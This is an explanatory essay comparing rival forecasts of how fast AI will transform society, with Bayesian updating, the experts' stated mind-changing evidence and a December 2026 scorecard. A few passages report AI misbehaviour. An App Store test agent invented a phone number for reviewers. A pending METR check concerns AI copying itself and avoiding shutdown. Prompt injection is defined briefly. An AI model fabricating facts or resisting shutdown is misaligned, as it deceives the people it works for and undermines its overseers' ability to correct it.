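The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. If experts the concerned group trusted agreed by 2030 that there was a solution in principle to AI alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 percent to 2 percent. The median skeptic's would stay at 0.1 percent, because theoretical arguments had not worried the skeptics in the first place. Skeptics wanted to see a dangerous system as evidence, while many concerned participants feared that the first clear demonstration might come too late.

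Each side also thought the other had more to prove. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while one concerned participant wrote that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction, as Carlsmith did, tends to give a low risk, and doing the same for the steps to survival tends to give a high one. With five independent conditions that each have a 70 percent chance of being met, the risk is about 17 percent if extinction requires all five and 83 percent if survival does. Discussing any one condition further would not settle which way to set up the problem. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimists on the podcast used slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists, 5.85 compared with 5.47, and suggest that the pessimists may have felt they had more to explain.

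Identity is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Each group was interested in what its own peers would think, which fits the idea that people want to agree with their friends, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not rule this out. But the participants could describe the other side fairly, and half of the concerned group moved away from their camp's more alarming estimates when they had a reason to. Nobody measured how attached participants were to their groups. Koçak and colleagues see identity more as a future danger, fearing that disagreements about forecasts and mechanisms, which evidence can still narrow, may harden into disputes about identity and values.

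Small shifts are also normal when experts collaborate with their critics. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars from other fields said whether such a project had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some had at least learned from their joint studies when each theory held and when it failed. The participants in the AI collaboration had no experiment to run, so they could only agree on what to watch for and wait until 2030.

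The two sides agreed that the risk was too high, even though they disagreed about its size. One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity would die was 1 percent or 25 percent. People who will never share a forecast may therefore still be able to work together on policy, as the people who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* later tried to do in a joint paper.

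## What evidence has each side said would change its mind?

Some people on each side have said in advance what evidence would persuade them that they were wrong about how fast AI will change the world. Their answers are more useful when that evidence is much more likely if one side is right than if the other is, because evidence that both sides expect can't settle the dispute.

To apply a likelihood ratio, start with odds instead of a probability. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. Then

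new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will soon transform society, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The skeptic's odds should rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17 percent. If the evidence is only 1.1 times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 5.5 percent. Similarly, a transformationalist who is 90 percent confident has odds of 9:1, and evidence that is four times as likely if the skeptics are right should lower them to 9:4, or about 69 percent.

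Neither person has changed sides. The skeptic would need three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of four, to pass 50 percent, or 31 with a ratio of 1.1. A skeptic who expected most of a year's good news about AI therefore has little reason to change their view because of it. Naming evidence in advance makes it harder for either side to decide afterward that it had expected whatever happened.

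### Two rival theses

The most detailed answers come from the groups behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which were published two weeks apart in April 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself, and to lead quickly to superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the other group, they expect this loop to begin within two to ten years. They think slow adoption in most of the economy would not matter much, because the AI companies, the government and the military would adopt the new systems first.

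Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game has no serious consequences. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but to avoid endangering people, each round could be only somewhat bolder than the last, so the process took more than two decades. They expect most important work to be more like driving than chess.

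The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If AI needs far more practice, that is because AI learns less from each example, and they see no reason why this should stay true. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much real-world practice an AI system needs to learn a new job, which people could measure.

### What would persuade the normal-technology side

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 discussion with Narayanan, Cotra described a series of possible results and asked him whether they would change his mind.

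One development that would change Narayanan's mind was a general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be "a big shift." When GPT-4 came out, people expected such assistants almost immediately, but developers ran into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack the system. If they overcame all these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would significantly change his assessment. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also convince him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

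The absence of an assistant is weaker evidence than its arrival. Suppose it had a 40 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2026 if AI is about to transform society, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. Its arrival would then be four times as likely if the transformationalists are right, but its absence would be only 1.5 times as likely if the skeptics are right. That absence would lower the transformationalist's confidence from 90 percent to about 86 percent. Cotra would probably move even less, because she worries that companies won't bother to build a great assistant before AI has sped up their research and made the job much easier.

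Seeing a system learn a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory would also persuade Narayanan. His examples were driving, wedding planning and drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. Strong transfer from games to open-ended work would count too, as would fluency in a new language learned from a phrasebook. These tests are well chosen because, under his theory, such learning has to happen largely in real organizations. But Cotra pointed out that outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether it has learned something or already knew it.

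As a smaller test of his own, Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot. He lets it go first and wins every time. When he asks why he is so good, it may reply that he must be able to read robot minds. He doubts that better reasoning would fix this failure to take context into account, but has said that experimental evidence to the contrary would shift his views.

A third kind of evidence would come from inside the AI companies. Cotra imagined internal records showing that AI systems had quickly gained authority over broad areas of work, and were leading teams, deciding on purchases and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would change his views on much of what they had discussed.

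Recursive self-improvement is a less clear case. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their framework would still apply if AI began to improve itself, because better software does not remove obstacles in the outside world. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. Self-improvement would therefore count against their thesis, but they don't say how much. They also expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, and the AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, only very fast growth. Unless the two sides agree on a threshold, they could watch the same gradual increase and never agree that self-improvement had been achieved.

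Kapoor and Narayanan predicted more firmly that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance decides much of what happens in both areas and that people already do nearly as well as possible.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting accuracy should be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have identified professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, and someone in 2010 would have named individual superforecasters, but teams of superforecasters have since done better. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not leave much room for improvement. A clear win for AI would therefore count heavily against Kapoor and Narayanan, but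 a failure would be only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project, which already accepts that there may be little room for improvement.

The result would also depend on which tools the human team could use. Kapoor and Narayanan count skill with tools, including AI, as part of human ability. If the team could use the same AI as its opponent, it would lose only when its judgment made the AI's answers worse. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, nevertheless treats both predictions as already false or soon to be false.

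Economic data are the easiest evidence to find. Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and Kapoor and Narayanan welcomed his answer on jobs. Economic growth had been average, American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable. Prospect magazine gives the example of radiology. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

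Rapid, widespread job losses would clearly count against Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but it is harder to say how slow the change must be to count in its favor. The AI Futures Project could not get them to name a date by which they would assign any particular probability to transformative AI. And many transformationalists do not expect large effects on employment yet. The LessWrong essay grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that this is the wrong question, and that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

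Evidence of danger would change Narayanan's mind about policy. He told Cotra that if attackers gained more than defenders as AI got better at hacking, he would be more willing to believe that there is a level of ability at which developers should slow down. Cotra also asked how he would respond if a randomized trial showed that AI could guide high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would prefer to control the materials, but could support some version of a pause if the evidence were strong enough and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

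### What would persuade people who expect transformation

Transformationalists have said less explicitly what would change their minds, partly because fewer people have asked them. In the April 2025 conversation, Cotra asked most of the questions, and Narayanan did not ask her what would change her mind. Most of the evidence that would change transformationalists' minds therefore has to be inferred from what their forecasts depend on.

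A stall in AI's abilities is the most obvious evidence that could change minds. *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) describes a slow path and a fast path. On the slow path, developers run short of data, larger models bring limited gains, and AI struggles with problems that aren't neatly defined, so progress is only incremental through 2035. On the fast path, AI generates useful training data, speeds up research and learns continuously, which could lead to AGI by 2028. A few years that matched the slow path would be good evidence against short timelines. Transformationalists do respond to such disappointments. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how forecasts shortened after the first reasoning models and lengthened again in the second half of 2025.

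The strongest evidence against the *AI 2027* group's forecast would be AI writing more and more of the code at AI companies without making their research much faster. The group calls self-improvement its key disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan, so a missing speedup would undermine its main reason for expecting superintelligence soon. A reader of the two groups' later joint paper raised a harder case, in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research by 2027 but people still have to come up with the important ideas. Research would go faster, but there might be no runaway growth. The *AI 2027* group would need to say whether it expects AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly, because otherwise both sides could cite that result as support.

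The third item is a failure to generalize beyond benchmarks. Cotra thinks companies are betting that practice in areas with plentiful data will transfer to areas with little. In her example, 10 million rounds of video games might reduce the real-world examples an AI lawyer needs from 10 million to 10,000. If systems kept getting better at games and code but still needed millions of examples for each new job, that bet would have failed. She said such a failure would also make the world safer, because harms would first appear in smaller forms that people could learn from.

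Some people have already treated AI's failures at everyday tasks as evidence. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* cites agents' trouble booking a round-trip flight as a reason to be more sympathetic to long timelines. According to the essay, if AI can't yet replace a travel clerk, it is too early to say that it will soon do nearly all remote work.

Nobody has put a number on any of these items, such as how long a stall must last or how small a research speedup must be. The adversarial collaboration got numbers from both sides, but they were mostly about extinction.

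### Why the lists differ

The normal-technology side mostly watches diffusion, the spread of AI into actual use, while the *AI 2027* side watches capabilities, especially at AI research. Cotra told Narayanan that he was asking when AI would have transformed every job, whereas she was asking where the first explosive consequence might appear. The answer to his question depends on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, but harmful uses can happen before those users adopt AI.

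In another 80,000 Hours interview, in October 2025, Cotra and her interviewer discussed a thousandfold disagreement about how much AI will affect economic growth. She thinks most disputes about AI come from different expectations of how much it will speed up science and technology. People who expect a huge effect see a small gain in AI's research ability as an early warning, while those who expect other bottlenecks to take over see it as one more improvement to a useful tool.

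The two sides disagree even about how widely AI is already used. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey in which about 12 percent of doctors used chatbots for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up one point from the year before. They also note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

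These numbers can all be correct, because trying a tool once and relying on it every day both count as "use." Kapoor and Narayanan think what matters most is how many hours people use the tools and for what purposes. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is not the same as importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Each side has chosen the measure that fits its theory, so another adoption survey is unlikely to resolve their disagreement unless they first agree on what it should count.

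They also differ over how to judge a test. Narayanan is wary of relying on narrow yes-or-no questions, which forecasters like because the results are hard to dispute. He would rather collect many indicators and use judgment to decide which worldview fits them better. This approach suits a broad claim about how technology spreads, but it leaves more room for people to see what they expected.

### The joint paper of November 2025

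At a two-day workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* group and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which he, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland revised until they all accepted it. *Asterisk* magazine published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

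The agreement depends on the paper's definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. Even the *AI 2027* group broadly accepts that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one part of research, another part holds the work up, so progress accelerates but not dramatically. The group adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

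Kapoor and Narayanan likewise conceded that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. This is the plainest statement of what would prove them wrong, but it is a poor early warning because the transformation would already have begun. They also allowed that strong AGI could come by a slower route, in which case their framework would still help.

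The shared predictions were more cautious than a summary can easily suggest.

| Prediction | When | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats experts on every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports | 2027 or 2028 | Possible |
| AI can't reliably do simple tasks, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | None of them would be very surprised |
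| AI is not dependable enough for settings that demand very high reliability | 2029 | Possible |
| Strong AGI has not arrived | Start of 2029 | Probably |
| The world looks basically as it did in 2025, and people still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Probably |
| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Stated without a separate hedge |
| AI is at least as important as the internet | No date | Agreed |

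The benchmark prediction covers a single system that has not been tuned for each test, and it includes tests with "AGI" in their name. The two sides disagree about what that result would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks are poor measures of the work they imitate, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group also sees a gap between scores and usefulness, but a smaller one, and treats results on some research engineering tests as important evidence that automated AI research is near.

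Benchmark saturation will therefore change few minds. If one side gives it an 88 percent chance and the other gives it 80, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and a skeptic who gave the other side's view a 5 percent chance would raise that to about 5.5 percent. The same is true of most developments that both sides expect before 2029, which is a good reason not to treat every model release as settling the debate.

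Evidence from before 2029 could still help tell the two views apart, because two people can agree on the likeliest outcome and disagree a great deal about how likely the alternative is. The *AI 2027* team accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but "only barely." Their median dates at that time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Suppose the transformationalist side gives strong AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving before 2029 and the skeptical side gives it 2 percent. Both think it probably won't, but its arrival would be 15 times as likely on the first view as on the second. If it did arrive, a skeptic who had given the transformationalist view a 5 percent chance of being right should raise that to 44 percent. If it didn't, a transformationalist who had been 90 percent confident in that view should drop to about 87 percent.

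The informative results are the ones the paper describes as unlikely. An AI system that independently discovered new science before 2029 would surprise both groups, but it should surprise Kapoor and Narayanan more, and the mathematical results of 2026 are already some evidence against the prediction that this won't happen. The paper would have been a better test if each author had given a probability for every prediction, because readers could then calculate how much a result should change that author's mind.

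The groups also agreed on policies that would produce more evidence. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during training, and governments to watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret. These policies follow from their disagreement as well as from caution, because the evidence that would matter most to both sides, a large speedup of research inside an AI company, is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

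### Indicators that could separate the two futures

The joint paper ended by promising measurements that would distinguish the two futures its authors described before either arrived. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a project that comes close to this, called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Its 17 members, including Narayanan, have a range of expectations about AI. They give an AI agent a long, messy real-world task, step in if it gets stuck on something incidental, and read the records of what it did.

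Their first agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing a review. It succeeded after two errors, forgetting where the right login details were and inventing a phone number for the reviewers. One of these errors needed a person to intervene. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on making and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent's repeated checks on the app's status.

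A test like this can show that something is possible, but one success can't show how often the agent would succeed, and reliability is a large part of what Narayanan doubts. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are small and hard to repeat, and want evaluators to publish the agent's records and state in advance how much help is allowed. They plan to test the automation of AI research next, which bears much more directly on the dispute than an app does. If the members also wrote down their expected chance of success before each run, readers could work out the likelihood ratio.

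Company demonstrations are hard to judge without the details. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released it, the code or the agents' records. Students often write simple operating systems as coursework, so the agents could have copied or remembered existing ones. Nobody outside Google could tell how much the agents had invented, but the five researchers still counted the result as further evidence that agents can work for a long time without getting stuck.

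Even a well-designed indicator can stop working as people adapt to it. Newman once proposed tracking the share of live problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that AI rather than people solves. Cotra pointed out that once AI can solve one kind of problem, programmers will use it to clear all problems of that kind, leaving open only the ones it can't solve. The indicator could stay low while AI took over most of the work. A fixed set of problems avoids this, but companies can train their models to do well on it.

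Kapoor and Narayanan are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for abilities that could have large effects in particular fields. They think such abilities are necessary for a transformation but not always sufficient. Their theory would gain support if an ability appeared and the effects did not follow, and would be seriously weakened if the effects followed within months.

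### Prizes and bets

In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI at 15 percent, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. Anyone who moved that estimate below 7 percent or above 35 percent could win $500,000. This meant lowering the odds by a factor of a little over two or raising them by a factor of about three. FTX collapsed that November and the fund's staff resigned, so the contest never showed whether the prizes would produce such an argument.

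Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. Several argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than many in Open Philanthropy's own circle believed. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be much higher than they were. The judges said that they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they liked some entries for making a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. A prize therefore didn't show that an essay had changed a judge's estimate. The contest did at least pay outsiders to work on the side of the argument that Sempere had complained was neglected.

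People have to be precise when they bet, but their bets are often weaker evidence of what would change their minds than they seem. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it fails, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

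At those stakes, Brundage's side is a good bet only for someone who thinks AI has at least a 91 percent chance of succeeding. Anyone less confident, including many people who expect AI to transform the world by 2030, should prefer Marcus's side. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence for skepticism, while a win for Brundage would be strong evidence that AI's abilities had grown very fast. Neither result would test Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because no task on the list requires a business or a government to change how it works.

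Someone who bets on catastrophe also can't collect if they win. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan solved this in 2017 by having Caplan pay $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But this amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent interest a year above inflation, so someone willing to borrow at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side without believing that AI is dangerous.

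## Whose forecasts held up, and who has changed their mind?

By December 2026, enough forecasts had come due to compare the two sides. People who expected fast progress had predicted AI capabilities more accurately. Skeptics were right that the economy would change little, but most people on the other side had predicted the same for these years.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities

In the widest comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected anything the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

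Todd has a stake in this result because in March 2025 he argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But he reports that his own forecasts were mostly too low. He made some of them as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and people from industry that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly.

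| Question | Who answered | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
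| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

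Dan Williams cites the 2022 tournament's Olympiad forecast as a sign that the record favors people with short timelines. One such surprise proves little, because about one in 43 events that a good forecaster rates at 2.3 percent should happen. The later results in mathematics are harder to explain as bad luck, because forecasters kept missing in the same direction.

The 2054 date was the median answer in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It was 28 years too late. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem came 21 months after they answered, and hundreds of other results followed in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. A week before that last proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

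Todd had given a major mathematical result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. Skeptics often raise the same doubt about benchmarks, and here it led someone who expected fast progress to set his forecast too low. He also explains two mistakes in his benchmark forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12, but on an exponential curve it is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20.

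Cautious forecasts did better across the 2022 tournament as a whole than on its AI benchmark questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between its groups of experts and superforecasters. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well for most questions about the world, and superforecasters earned their reputation partly by doing so, but it failed on AI benchmarks because scores were changing fast.

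People who sought out the subject predicted a single year of AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median respondent expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. The median was too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on a hacking test, and too high by 7 points on a test of fixing software bugs. The errors ran in both directions, as one would expect from people without a strong lean toward fast or slow progress.

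### How AI 2027 graded itself

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, checked its many numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace the scenario predicted, and put overall progress at about 65 percent of that pace. Averaging the predictions individually instead of grouping them by category would have given 75 percent, but they thought that method was worse. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75 percent under their preferred method too.

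A slower pace lengthens the wait for each milestone. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI take over coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those waits become 32 and 51 months, putting the milestones in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, they become 28 and 44 months, or August 2027 and December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they used a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

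Some of the scenario's predictions were well off. It predicted that the best score on the bug-fixing test would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score rose to 74.5 percent. But it underestimated revenue. By Todd's account, it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

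The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research got the worst grade, and it matters most to the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that by the end of 2025 the speedup had only reached the level they had assumed for the start of the scenario. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic took the low grade to mean the central part of the forecast was failing. Kokotajlo replied that the speedup had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. That is a fair defense of the predicted growth, but it also means they had overestimated how useful AI already was in the spring of 2025.

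People who grade their own predictions can be generous, especially when a prediction has no number. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their predictions without numbers to be on pace. But they published every numerical prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, and they chose the less flattering way of averaging.

### What went the skeptics' way

Todd reports that AI has had no large effect on economic growth or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. The economic data therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view but are not strong evidence against their opponents' view. The failed predictions were older, bolder claims that a particular job would disappear by a particular year, such as Hinton's about radiologists.

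AI has also produced much more output than people have put to use. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts this kind of lag.

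Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Lifland argued on Second Thoughts that the growth in companies' spending on AI should count for much more than stories about their struggles to adopt it. The newsletter's writer replied that revenue was enormous for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as benchmark scores suggest. Both can be right, since revenue of $100 billion a year exceeded nearly everyone's forecast but is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. It could double several times before it showed up clearly in growth figures.

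### What became of the evidence named in advance

| Evidence that people named in advance | Position in December 2026 | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A long stall in AI's abilities | It did not happen | Transformationalists |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, probably mostly because of AI | Transformationalists |
| AI runs broad areas of work inside an AI company | Partly true at Anthropic, under human supervision | Transformationalists, somewhat |
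| AI independently discovers new science before 2029 | It happened in mathematics | Transformationalists, although both sides had predicted otherwise |
| AI's skills fail to spread beyond tasks a computer can check | METR found much weaker work on tasks that need judgment | Skeptics |
| Fast, widespread job losses | They have not happened | Skeptics, slightly |
| A personal assistant that works out of the box by the end of 2026 | Several are on sale, but their reliability is unclear | Nobody yet |
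| AI clearly beats trained people at political forecasting or persuasion | Still disputed | Nobody yet |
| Strong AGI before 2029; the bet between Marcus and Brundage; METR finding that AI can copy itself and avoid being switched off | Not yet due | Nobody yet |

#### Personal assistants

Narayanan had said that a general assistant good enough for him to want to use would be a big shift in his view. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2 (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026).

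The products exist, and plenty of people have tried one. But people who set up an account may not trust an agent with a credit card, and neither company's figures cover how often its agent makes mistakes. Small error rates add up on long errands. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a ten-step errand without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time. Narayanan's test also depends on his judgment, and he does not appear to have said publicly whether any of these agents passes it.

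#### AI's speedup of AI research

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studying the company's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

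The forecasts in *AI 2027* would have looked weaker if AI had written more and more of the companies' code without speeding up their research, but that did not happen at Anthropic, at least. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This resembles the internal evidence that Narayanan said would change his views, although Anthropic relied on its own models' ratings, and people still supervised the work.

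The estimate of a doubled pace is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR could not freely examine Anthropic's systems, and it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still free to state its main conclusions.

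Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the result already meets Anthropic's published threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress," which requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. If she is right, this casts doubt on a second point on which both groups agreed in their joint paper of November 2025, that progress in AI research would accelerate before strong AGI arrived, "but not dramatically so." They did not define "dramatically," so either group could still dispute that the acceleration qualifies.

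#### Independent discovery

The joint paper in Asterisk also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction failed ten months later, when an internal OpenAI model produced the proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe a heated dispute about how much credit for it belongs to human mathematicians. The prediction is still hard to defend, even on the grounds that mathematics is not an experimental science, because it made no exception for mathematics and AI authored hundreds of further results in October.

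Both groups were wrong, so neither can claim to have been proved right. Narayanan and Kapoor should still change their views more, since they expected strong AGI much later. The failed prediction also shows that agreement between opponents can be overrated. Six people with opposed views of the future had looked for predictions they could all accept, and one of the firmest was among the first to fail. All six were working from the same 2025 systems, so their errors were probably not independent.

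### Who changed their dates

The *AI 2027* group first moved to later dates, then to much earlier ones. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November, Kokotajlo's was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed direction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. New measurements had convinced them that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.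 With steady four-month doublings, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so roughly a third of the revision came from one person's judgment of a product.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected such a system in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

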